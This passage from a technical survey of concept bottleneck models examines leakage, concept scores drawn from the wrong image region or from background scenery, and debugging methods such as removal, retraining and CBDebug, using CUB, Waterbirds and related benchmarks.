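| No added term | 0.0198 | Not compared here | 77.9% |
| Loss with all concepts corrected | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 78.2% |
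| The same, plus a penalty on harmful steps | Not compared here | 0.0004 | 78.1% |

Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term did what it was designed to do, since correcting every concept no longer made the predictions worse on average. But 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful stage. The penalty on harmful steps reduced this to 51.4%. For a set $S$ of concepts that are already correct and one further concept $i$, that penalty is

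$$\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the class loss after correcting the concepts in $S$. It is zero if the next correction helps or changes nothing. Training applies it to randomly chosen steps, because 50 concepts allow far too many combinations to check them all.

The harm is milder than the figure of 91.2% suggests. Any increase in loss counts as harm, however small, and the largest increase along a path averaged about a quarter of the harm that full correction caused in the untreated model. The corrections were also made in random order, whereas a person would probably start with the concepts that looked most doubtful or important. Still, a user who makes three correct changes cannot tell whether the model is at one of the harmful stages.

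The study supports part of each position. Corrections can still help a model that has hidden information and high accuracy, so leakage doesn't necessarily prevent intervention from working. But the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that a correction helps, and the loss term meant to encourage them leaves a problem in the most likely kind of use. Harm increased as the concept list explained less of the class, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary. But all three CUB models had a hidden channel, so comparing them can't show how much of the harm came from leakage. Verghese and colleagues note that correcting one of several related concepts can create an unfamiliar combination even when the list is complete.

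### No leakage, but the wrong evidence

A concept score can be free of leakage without depending on the property in its name. For example, a model that recognises CUB's species by their plumage could output exactly 3 for "curved beak" whenever the species has that label. The minimal model's penalty and the leakage measured by Makonnen and colleagues would both be zero. Correcting the score could also work perfectly, even though the model never used the beak.

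Leakage measures can't show which part of an image a concept predictor responds to, because they compare only the concept's representation, its label and the class. Two predictors with identical outputs on the test photographs have the same measured leakage, even if one responds to beaks and the other to wings.

The minimal model's penalty can encourage the network to use proxy evidence. If a thrasher is photographed from behind, its beak may be hidden, but the species-level label is still "curved beak". The penalty pulls the representation towards 3, and the network can reach that value only by using the rest of the bird or the scene. A less certain score would reflect the visible evidence more faithfully, but the penalty discourages it.

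Training methods that reduce leakage don't necessarily improve grounding. Galliamov and colleagues point out that in the work of Margeloiu and colleagues, independent training came closest to the goals of the original design, yet heat maps suggested that concepts from independent, joint and sequential training all often lacked meaningful visual evidence. To find out whether a score depends on a bird's beak or its plumage, someone has to change each separately and see which change affects the score.

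## Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the object

A "curved beak" score can match its labels without depending on the beak, because other parts of the bird can also predict the label. Some features usually occur together, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. Species is an even better predictor, since the usual CUB labels are the same for every bird of a species. Researchers have tested for this reliance on proxies since 2021, at first with heat maps and later by covering, blurring or replacing parts of the picture.

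### Heat maps for wings and legs

Margeloiu and colleagues asked which pixels a concept score depends on. Their main tool was Integrated Gradients, which starts from an uninformative picture $x'$, such as random noise, and moves in small steps to the photograph $x$. At each step it computes how much a small change in pixel $i$ would change $g_j$, the score for concept $j$. The pixel's share of the score is

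$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

CUB has separate concepts for solid, spotted and striped wings, so Margeloiu and colleagues averaged the saliency maps for these concepts to get one for "wing pattern". The averaged map covered the whole bird, under both joint and independent training. For "leg color" they also tried two other gradient methods, and none of the three highlighted the legs. The models had predicted the concepts correctly on all these images.

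Joint training alone can't explain why models predict concepts from the wrong part of the object, because this also happens under independent training, where the class loss never updates the concept predictor. On knee X-rays, though, independent training did keep extra information out of the concept scores. Margeloiu and colleagues built models with a single concept and measured their typical error in predicting the severity of arthritis. Joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, well below the 0.59 to 0.80 of a classifier given the concept's true value, so their scores must have carried information beyond that value. Independent models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as the classifier's.

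A heat map for one concept can also mislead when viewed alone. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) shows one model's maps for a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow. The maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill are very similar, so someone who saw only the breast map might wrongly conclude that the model had found the breast. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that existing heat-map methods may be poorly suited to concept models, which is a good reason to test the scores in other ways.

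### Concepts that occur together

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens when two concepts nearly always appear together. They used three tests:

- **Concept removal:** edit the concept out of the picture and check whether the prediction changes from present to absent.
- **Pointing game:** check whether the brightest point of a heat map falls inside an outline of the concept.
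- **Split accuracy:** compare a concept's accuracy on images where it and a second concept are both present or both absent with its accuracy on images where only one of them is present.

Split accuracy needs images that show one concept without the other, but it needs no outlines or editing. On CUB, the gap between the two accuracies was largest for the most strongly correlated concept pairs. In one photograph, a model still gave high scores to three bill concepts after the bill was edited out, and to two of them after the whole head was removed.

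Heidemann and colleagues controlled the correlations by generating scenes of simple 3D shapes. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) always appeared together or not at all. On test scenes where the shapes varied independently, the model was 99.5% accurate for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. It had learned to detect the torus and used it to predict the icosphere. In training sets with weaker correlations, icosphere accuracy fell only when the correlation was above about 0.9, although it fell at lower correlations when the model had less training data. A test set with the same correlations as the training set did not reveal the problem.

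Correlating two shapes sometimes also lowered accuracy for a third. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7%, probably because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy to 99.0%. At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to scenes with only one of the two correlated shapes raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%. This can't work when the correlation is perfect, because there are no such scenes.

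Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a formula for how accurate a predictor can be without using the concept at all. Suppose there are $s$ clues from other concepts. Each is present in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and when it is present, it gives the right answer at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. A predictor that uses only these clues can then have an error of at most

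$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

If five clues are each present in half the images and right 95% of the time, the bound on the error rate is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. The second term is the chance that no clue is present. It assumes that the clues occur independently, which bird parts often don't. Still, the formula shows how a "tail colour" score could be accurate without information from the tail.

### The Concept Trustworthiness Score

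Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the heat-map check into a benchmark. (This is a different group from the one that planted green dots in skin images.) They crop each CUB photograph to the bird, compute a heat map for a concept that is present, and draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's highest point. The concept passes if the marked position of its body part lies inside the box. If concept $j$ passes on $m_j$ of the $n_j$ images that show it, the model's score over $k$ concepts is the average pass rate:

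$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{m_j}{n_j}$$

The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 11.7% to 26.2%, depending on the underlying network. Hard models scored 10.4% to 28.1%, and label-free models 12.0% to 32.3%. If the images are 224 pixels wide, as is usual, the box covers 16% of the picture, so a point placed at random would pass at most about 16% of the time. The ordinary model's results with vision transformers (11.7% to 13.7%) would then be no better than random placement.

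The score depends on an accurate heat map, and heat maps are less reliable for transformers, whose patch vectors mix information from the whole image. Huang and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on a heat map. A model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for one bird, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the image.

### Covering one part at a time

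Raman and colleagues did this systematically by blacking out the area around a concept's body part and measuring how much the concept's score changed, then repeating this with unrelated parts. Covering the tail should change the score for "tail colour" a lot, while covering the head should not change it. They ran the test on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls. The table gives the average change in the score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The probabilistic model is a variant that represents each concept by a distribution over vectors.

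| Model | CUB, own part covered | CUB, unrelated part covered | COCO, own object covered | COCO, unrelated object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Label-free model | 0.053 | 0.052 | not tested | not tested |

On CUB, covering one part rather than another made almost no difference. Filling the area with average colours instead of black gave a similar result. On COCO, the ordinary model responded more to a concept's own object, so the problem was less severe.

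Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models (CEMs) and probabilistic models as a possible improvement because their scores change less when someone covers an unrelated part. But they also change less when someone covers the right part, and a "tail colour" score that changes by 0.008 when the tail is covered hardly measures the tail. Saralajew and colleagues also interpret these results as a sign that the scores are insensitive to the regions they should depend on.

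Networks can also predict concepts from the wrong part of an image when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues generated pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape could not be used to predict another. Seven-layer networks learned the concepts perfectly. Covering the shape that a concept described changed its score by 0.5 on average, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.05. But the most damaging pixel changes the researchers could find outside that shape's region could move the score from one extreme to the other. These pixel patterns don't occur in ordinary photographs, so this failure matters less for everyday use than the result on CUB.

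### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Covering a part doesn't test how the model responds when the part is visible but unusual for the species. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures of CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator produced each picture alongside a second one in which the new attribute was easier to draw, linking the two in the early steps. A vision-language model and then human checkers filtered the results. People identified the new attribute 94% of the time.

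Concept bottleneck models trained on the usual species-level labels detected the new attribute in 40.8% of pictures (independent training) or 34.3% (joint training), although their concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs was about 96%. A CEM detected it in 45.7%. Bader and colleagues stress that these figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, since most concepts are absent from most birds and a model will often predict "absent" when the evidence is unclear. The independent model still predicted the old attribute in 48% of the pictures, which is more telling. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, one model predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay.

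CLIP and similar models had to choose among all the options for a body part, so random guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. They chose the new attribute in 39% to 47% of pictures and the old one in 18% to 27%. Training on a huge range of images and texts therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### What the CUB labels can support

Most of these tests used CUB, and *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that the dataset's species-level labels may explain the failures. These labels mark a concept as present even when it isn't visible in the photograph. Labelling each image separately makes the test fairer, because a concept is then marked as present only when it is visible.

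Saralajew and colleagues audited both kinds of label in October 2026. For the 112 commonly used concepts, the species-level labels agree with the original per-image labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that the annotators were sure about raises agreement to 84% but discards almost half of the pairs. Some disagreements arise because a tail or leg is hidden, or because the majority vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Annotators also made mistakes, sometimes describing parts that the photograph doesn't show. In about 65% of the disagreements, the annotator had marked the concept as present and the species-level label said it was absent.

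A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore get about 82% on the usual test, but the standard models get about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that models can only score this high by predicting what is typical of the species. The 82% isn't a strict limit, since a careful observer would avoid some of the annotators' mistakes, but a second result also supports their conclusion. When they scored the same models against the per-image labels, accuracy fell to 81%, close to the 82% that a model would get if it only recognised the species and looked up its list of concepts.

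Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the concepts identify a species. They gave three kinds of classifier the true concept labels for each image, but not the image itself. The best, a small neural network, named the correct species 37.5% of the time. Species-level labels would be useless for this test, because each species has its own list of labels and a classifier could look it up. Published concept models often exceed 70%, so much of their accuracy must come from something other than the per-image labels. That extra information may be legitimate, since a photograph can show exactly how curved a beak is, while the label records only yes or no. For this reason, they treat 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range.

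### What the scores leave out

If a model's predictions really depend on its displayed concept scores, a new classifier that receives only those scores should be about as accurate as the model. For each frozen model, Saralajew and colleagues fitted one linear classifier, called a probe, to the scores and another to the scores rounded to zeros and ones. For the CEM, they also fitted a probe to the embeddings.

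| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | From embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | none |
| CEM | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Concept bottleneck model | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | none |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With per-image labels, the CEM lost 15 points when the probe had only the scores, and recovered all of them when the probe had the embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain the species information missing from the scores, but in a form a user can't read. The probing method is unlikely to explain the weaker result from the scores, because the embedding probe did so well.

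The ordinary model's small gap is harder to interpret. Its class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards, which alone could account for a few points.

With species-level labels, rounding the scores made almost no difference. Each species has its own pattern of zeros and ones, so a model that uses rounded scores and gets the pattern right has also identified the species. Rounding can remove the fine differences that formal leakage measures detect, but it can't show whether the model predicted "curved beak" from the beak.

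### Shrinking the visible patch

Saralajew and colleagues tested where the class information in the scores comes from by varying the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect one position in the feature grid. They replaced ResNet-50 with versions of BagNet, a related design that limits each position to a small square patch. The model scores each concept by the highest cosine similarity between the concept's learned vector and the features at any position. They trained the model only on the concept labels, then used a linear probe to predict the species from the scores.

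| Area available to each position | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | Concepts and species together | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Shrinking the input from the whole image to a 33-pixel patch lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the class information in the original scores therefore seems to depend on a wider view. A smaller patch isn't always better, because a 9-pixel square can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern across the breast.

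Joint training had the opposite effect, raising species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowering concept accuracy by 20 points. Even with small patches, the class loss pushed the scores away from the concepts they were supposed to represent and towards features that separate species.

Saralajew and colleagues had suspected two other routes. The first was that concepts share a feature vector, but in this design sharing lowered both accuracies, to 77% and 21% with 33-pixel patches, probably because several concepts in the same patch then competed for one direction. The second was the length of the feature vector, which can raise many scores at once. In a separate standard model, fixing the lengths of both the feature and concept vectors cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. This suggests that length carries class information, but the main experiment did not vary it.

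The model with 33-pixel patches and concept-only training is the strictest version that still predicts concepts well. Its 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true labels support, so its predicted concepts carry a similar amount of information, but many of them don't come from the right patch.

### Why the head stands for the wings and tail

Small patches make it possible to trace a score to the square that produced it, without a heat map. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that square lay within about 34 pixels of the concept's body part, in images 224 pixels wide. They used only images where the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted the concept. They did not give the model the part positions during training.

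| Part that the concept describes | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on species-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Every brown thrasher has the same labels, so the best evidence for any of its concepts is whatever best identifies the species, and for many species that is the head.

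Suppose ten photographs show a long-tailed species. The head is visible in all ten, but the tail is hidden in four. One detector responds to long tails, and another responds to that species' head.

| | Agrees with species-level labels | Agrees with ideal per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tail detector | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Head detector | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The species-level label is "long tail" in every photograph, even when the tail is hidden, so training favours the head detector. If annotators label a photograph "long tail" only when they can see one, training favours the tail detector. Differences between individual birds have a similar effect, since a model can't tell from the head that one bird has a spotted breast if others of its species have the same head but no spots.

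Real per-image labels are weaker than this example suggests. Annotators sometimes described hidden parts, and the training gave answers marked "not visible" only a tenth of the usual weight. This may partly explain why the head bias shrank but did not disappear. Tails and legs were still rarely located correctly, perhaps because they are small and at the edge of the bird. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues compared concepts such as "yellow wing" and "yellow belly" and measured how often the score's patch lay closer to the concept's own part than to the other. It did so 52% of the time with species-level labels and 57% with per-image labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

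Results on the pictures from Bader and colleagues look similar. Independent models trained on per-image labels detected the removed attribute in 26% of pictures, down from 48%. But they also detected the new attribute less often (33%, down from 41%), so they may just have predicted "absent" more often.

### Blurring the part

Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the body part that each positive concept describes. For comparison, they also blurred a random area and an unrelated part. They tested the strict 33-pixel model and a CEM, both trained on species-level labels.

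| | Strict 33-pixel model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fall in score when the part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| How much more than for a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| How much more than for an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the raw falls, and the ratio of 0.437 to 0.034 does not mean that the strict model is 13 times better grounded. The models use different networks, image preparation and score scales, and they were tested on different image-concept pairs. Near the top of the probability range, a large change in the logit can also change the probability very little. If a logit falls from 6 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953.

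Comparisons within each model are safer. The CEM's scores fell by almost the same amount whether the blur covered the right part or an unrelated one. But blurring the right part changed its predicted species in about a fifth of cases. A user watching the scores would see almost no change and couldn't tell why the prediction had changed.

On average, the strict model's scores responded more to blurring the right part than to the controls, but head concepts account for most of that average. Blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts and by only 0.135 for other concepts. This would be expected if the model also used the head as evidence for wings and tails.

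### How far these results reach

The audit's reference labels are its weakest point. One annotator labelled each photograph, and the models trained on those labels ranked images only moderately well, with concept AUCs of 0.64 to 0.70. Some of the gap between 37.5% and 70% must therefore come from errors and missing detail in the labels. The evidence from part positions and blurring is stronger because it doesn't depend on the 37.5% figure being right.

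The patch-size experiment also doesn't test every combination of design choices, and BagNet differs from ResNet-50 in more than its receptive field. If BagNet's features are weaker in general, some of the fall from 72% to 43% is unrelated to proxy evidence. For these reasons, Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the differences as exact causal effects. They also didn't test whether correcting the misplaced concepts leads to wrong predictions, although it plausibly could.

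All of the audit's results come from CUB, where the species-level labels make the problem unusually likely. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, found a similar problem in FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from interchangeable parts. They trained models on 40 classes and tested them on 10 new combinations of the same parts. A jointly trained model was at least 94% accurate for every part on the familiar classes, but its accuracy on the new combinations fell to 26% for tails and 72% for beaks. Networks that received only a crop of each part stayed at 98% or above, so the new birds' parts were still easy to recognise.

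Ngo and colleagues also measured how much one part of a bird affects the model's prediction for another. For example, they took birds whose tail was not the kind that usually accompanies their beak and counted how often the model predicted the usual tail anyway. Then they covered the beak and counted again. Averaged over all pairs of parts, covering the other part lowered this kind of error by 5.5 percentage points for the joint model and not at all for the networks with crops. The drop is direct evidence that the joint model uses one part to predict another, but it is too small to explain most of that model's mistakes.

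Better labels helped here too, but many errors remained. Ngo and colleagues used a table of each class's parts and accepted a prediction only if the predicted parts matched exactly one class. On new classes, 93% of the joint model's accepted predictions were wrong. When they trained it only on visible parts and ignored its predictions for parts that a separate detector couldn't find, 60% were still wrong. On photographs of real traffic signs in new combinations, 99.8% of the joint model's accepted predictions were wrong. Of the wrong symbols it predicted, 84% appear with the same frame in the training signs, compared with 18% expected from how common the symbols are.

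## Background features inside concept embeddings

A concept's representation can also have background bias, meaning that it depends on scenery outside the object the concept describes. For example, a "fox" vector has background bias if it detects foxes better in fields than on roads.

Some concepts represent scenery, such as "water", or the tree-trunk concept that one model learned from CUB's class labels. Their vectors should respond to the background, although a person may still decide that a bird classifier shouldn't use them. But if the score for an object concept such as "duck-like body" rises because the photograph shows a lake, the concept has come to include scenery that its name doesn't mention. Other concepts include context in their normal meaning. For example, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, describe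 ships in satellite images with phrases such as "elongated shape cutting through the water".

These cases call for different treatment. A user can delete "water" from a classifier, but deleting "duck-like body" would remove information about the duck as well as the lake. A test that swaps backgrounds would also wrongly flag "cutting through the water", because that score should fall when the ship's background changes from water to a field.

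### How a fox vector picks up grass

Suppose a network computes two features for each photograph. The first, $z_1$, measures animal shape. It averages 1 for photographs with a fox and −1 for the rest, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The second, $z_2$, is 1 if there is grass and −1 if there isn't. Half the photographs show a fox. Grass appears in 90% of those and 10% of the others, so the correlation $r$ between foxes and grass is 0.8.

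A researcher now fits a fixed concept vector by least squares, choosing the two weights whose weighted sum comes closest to 1 for foxes and −1 for everything else. The solution is

$$w_1 = \frac{1-r^2}{1+\sigma^2-r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-r^2}$$

The grass weight $w_2$ is zero only if grass and foxes are unrelated or the shape feature has no noise. Otherwise, grass helps classify images in which the shape is unclear. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the weights are 0.59 for shape and 0.33 for grass. The values in the table are calculated on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve and a positive score means "fox".

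| Photograph | Average score | Errors with both features | Errors with shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox on grass | 0.92 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Fox on a road | 0.26 | 19% | 2.3% |
| Grass without a fox | −0.26 | 19% | 2.3% |
| Road without a fox | −0.92 | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The vector that includes grass makes slightly fewer errors overall on photographs like those used in training (2.0% against 2.3%), so it would score better on an ordinary accuracy test. But it misses foxes on roads eight times as often as the other vector.

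If the researcher pastes the foxes onto random backgrounds before fitting the vector, $r$ becomes zero and so does the grass weight. This works only if the network represents shape and grass as separate features. Suppose its only useful feature is $z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$. That feature averages 1.5 for foxes on grass and 0.5 for foxes on a road. The bias is in the network, so better example images can't remove it.

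### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, looked for this effect in three convolutional classifiers, two vision transformers and two object detectors. They tested more than 50 concepts, such as "red fox" and "park bench", from two image collections with object outlines.

The concept vectors were fitted in two ways. Net2Vec, which marks the positions in an image where a concept appears, fits one vector to all of a concept's example images. The other method fits a separate vector, called a local concept embedding, to each image. For a photograph of a fox in snow, this vector only has to separate the fox from the snow in that photograph. Averaging a concept's local embeddings gives one vector that can be tested on new images.

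Schwalbe and colleagues cut out each object along its outline and replaced everything around it, using three kinds of background:

- **Scene photographs:** one picture from Places205, a collection covering 205 kinds of scene.
- **Patchworks:** the area around each of eight random points, filled with a piece of a scene photograph.
- **Generated scenes:** pictures of jungles, deserts, outer space and so on from a text-to-image model.

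Pasting a fox onto a photograph that already contains a fox would invalidate the test, so the researchers discarded any background for which an image classifier ranked the concept's class among its top five predictions.

The main test used scene photographs sorted into ten groups, such as fields, roads and machinery. The measure of how well each vector outlined its object was intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The table shows the percentage change in IoU compared with the same objects on a random mixture of backgrounds. The figures are means over all seven networks, for averaged local embeddings from a late layer.

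| Concept | Field | Forest | Indoors | Machinery | Road | Original background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | +4.8 | +7.1 | −12.7 | −15.8 | −2.4 | +21.1 |
| African elephant | +5.4 | +2.9 | −11.7 | −17.2 | −2.8 | +14.3 |
| Wild boar | +4.6 | +6.0 | −8.3 | −11.1 | +0.1 | +16.8 |
| Hamster | −1.5 | −1.7 | +1.7 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +13.9 |
| Street sign | +3.7 | +6.7 | −8.8 | −11.3 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
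| Boathouse | +24.2 | +18.6 | −36.0 | −38.9 | −13.2 | +20.4 |

Schwalbe and colleagues provide good evidence that backgrounds affect concept vectors, but weak evidence that the networks they tested overlook animals on roads. They call the results on roads alarming, and their main example is a wild animal that a car fails to detect, but the drops in IoU for wild animals on roads are small. If the fox's IoU is close to the late-layer average of 0.48, a drop of 2.4% is about 0.01. The larger drops on roads are for objects such as boathouses, ballpoint pens (9.8%) and, oddly, street signs.

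Worse performance on one kind of background doesn't prove that a concept's embedding includes background features. Most objects are harder to outline in front of machinery, probably because it has so much texture. Differences between concepts are more informative. Foxes are much harder to outline indoors, while hamsters are slightly easier. Foxes are also easier to outline in forests and fields, although one would expect vegetation to make this harder. Schwalbe and colleagues think that such concept vectors probably use the vegetation as extra evidence for the animal.

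The test design also affects some of the numbers. The IoU for "potted plant" falls by 21% in front of gardens, perhaps because the vector marks real plants in the background and the test counts them as errors. The same could happen with chairs, since most indoor scenes contain one. The filter can't catch every case like this, though the trends were the same without it. Pasting also leaves unnatural edges and lighting, which may partly explain why results are better with the original backgrounds.

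### Bias in the examples or in the network

To find the source of the bias, Schwalbe and colleagues refitted the vectors to images with random backgrounds. If the new vector does better across backgrounds, the old one had probably encoded scenery from its example images. If it still does badly on some backgrounds, the network itself may represent the object and scenery together.

The new vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the old ones. They outlined objects better on random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original backgrounds, so at least part of the bias came from the examples. The concepts that improved most included "cow", "dog" and "dining table". The original "cow" vector had done about as well on roads as on other backgrounds, so testing it on roads alone would not have revealed the problem.

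Some drops remained after refitting, but these are harder to attribute to the network, because an object in front of machinery may be difficult to outline even with a vector that encodes no background. The results may also slightly overstate the improvement, since both refitting and testing used pasted images.

This remedy takes little work if outlines of the objects are available. One new background per image and one late layer were enough, and neither extra backgrounds nor the patchworks clearly helped. The remedy fails if the network doesn't separate objects from scenery, and it is wrong for a concept whose meaning includes its surroundings. It also improves only the concept vector, not the network, which may still use grass to recognise foxes. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found cause the networks to make mistakes.

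### Deleting scenery from a bird classifier

A user can try to remove background bias from a concept bottleneck model by deleting the concepts that describe scenery. Researchers often test this on Waterbirds, a dataset where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Its images show birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto land or water scenes. The background matches the kind of bird in about 95% of the training images, but doesn't predict it in the test images.

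Bénard and colleagues used Waterbirds to test their Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Model. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to CLIP's similarity scores, then rewrites the ensemble as a sum with one curve per concept. A concept's contribution can therefore jump at a threshold instead of rising in a straight line. The model selected about ten concepts per class from a list of 533. They included "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak", but also "sea", "lake", "harbor" and "tree".

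The researchers sorted the chosen concepts by hand into bird concepts and background concepts. They counted "tree-clinging-like body" as a bird concept, though CLIP may well score it higher when the image contains a tree. They then removed one group at a time and either left the rest of the model unchanged or retrained it on the remaining concepts. The table shows each version's accuracy.

| Concepts kept | Retrained? | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Average |
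|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 99.6% | 58.0% | 89.3% | 34.9% | 70.4% |
| Bird only | No | 100.0% | 97.7% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 61.4% |
| Bird only | Yes | 98.9% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 41.3% | 72.7% |
| Background only | Yes | 99.1% | 47.6% | 90.0% | 23.2% | 65.0% |

Deleting the background concepts without retraining made the model classify almost every image as a landbird, probably because "sea" and "lake" had supplied much of the evidence for waterbirds and the rest of the model was not adjusted to compensate. Accuracy for landbirds pictured on water rose greatly, but only because the model gave nearly every image that label.

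Retraining restored the balance between the classes, and both difficult groups ended up better than at the start. But the retrained model still recognised 83% of waterbirds on water and only 41% on land, even though it had no concepts left with names like "sea". If its scores had depended only on the bird, the two figures should have been about the same. Most likely, the scores for concepts named after birds still include information about the scenery. CLIP compares the whole image with a phrase, so a photograph of the sea may well score higher for "duck-like body" even if the bird is a sparrow. Retraining on images where water still goes with waterbirds also rewards the model for using this information.

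The last row shows the reverse problem, that the "background" scores also hold information about the bird. The model in that row correctly classified 99.1% of landbirds on land. If it had used only scenery, it would have called the same share of waterbirds on land "landbird" and classified only 0.9% of them correctly, but it classified 23.2% correctly. Sorting concepts by name therefore doesn't cleanly separate birds from scenery.

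Deleting a concept lowers accuracy more when the class predictor relied more heavily on it. Bénard and colleagues also trained models on photographs in which beds usually had cats on them, then tested them on beds with dogs. When they deleted "cat" from a model with a single layer of weights, its accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero. The accuracy of their own model fell only from 87% to 82%, because its evidence for "bed" was spread more widely.

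### Changing the training data after removal

In ordinary retraining, using scenery still helps a model classify the training images. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) address this weakness in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* with CBDebug, a method that uses the deleted concepts to decide which images should get more weight.

It first records each training image's scores for the unwanted concepts, such as "beach" and "forest". It then makes a shuffled copy of the data in which these scores go with randomly chosen class labels, and trains a small classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an image's pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

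$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Suppose half of the training images show waterbirds and 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real pairs but 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 25/2.5 = 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of about 0.53. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the class.

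Because a few images with very large weights can make training unstable, CBDebug also changes some images with low weights. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird".

Six people each examined the concepts of two models and marked the ones they considered irrelevant to the task. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts from image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses roughly 10 to 30 text concepts scored by CLIP. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds for the combination of bird and background that the model classified least accurately.

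| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Removal | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removal and retraining with weights | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| CBDebug (weights and changed images) | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that removing scenery concepts hurts Post-hoc CBM because the model has so few concepts that it is left with little else to base its predictions on. Ordinary retraining also let the model use scenery again through other concepts. After users had deleted concepts such as "sea", "harbor" and "forest", the retrained model's most important concepts included "water", "bamboo" and "green primary color". With CBDebug, the top five concepts for each class all described birds.

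Despite those names, the scores can still reflect the background. In Post-hoc CBM, CBDebug retrains only the final layer of weights. This can make the class predictor rely less on a score affected by the background, but each image's "duck-like body" score from CLIP stays the same. In PIP-Net, the whole network is retrained, so the concepts themselves can change.

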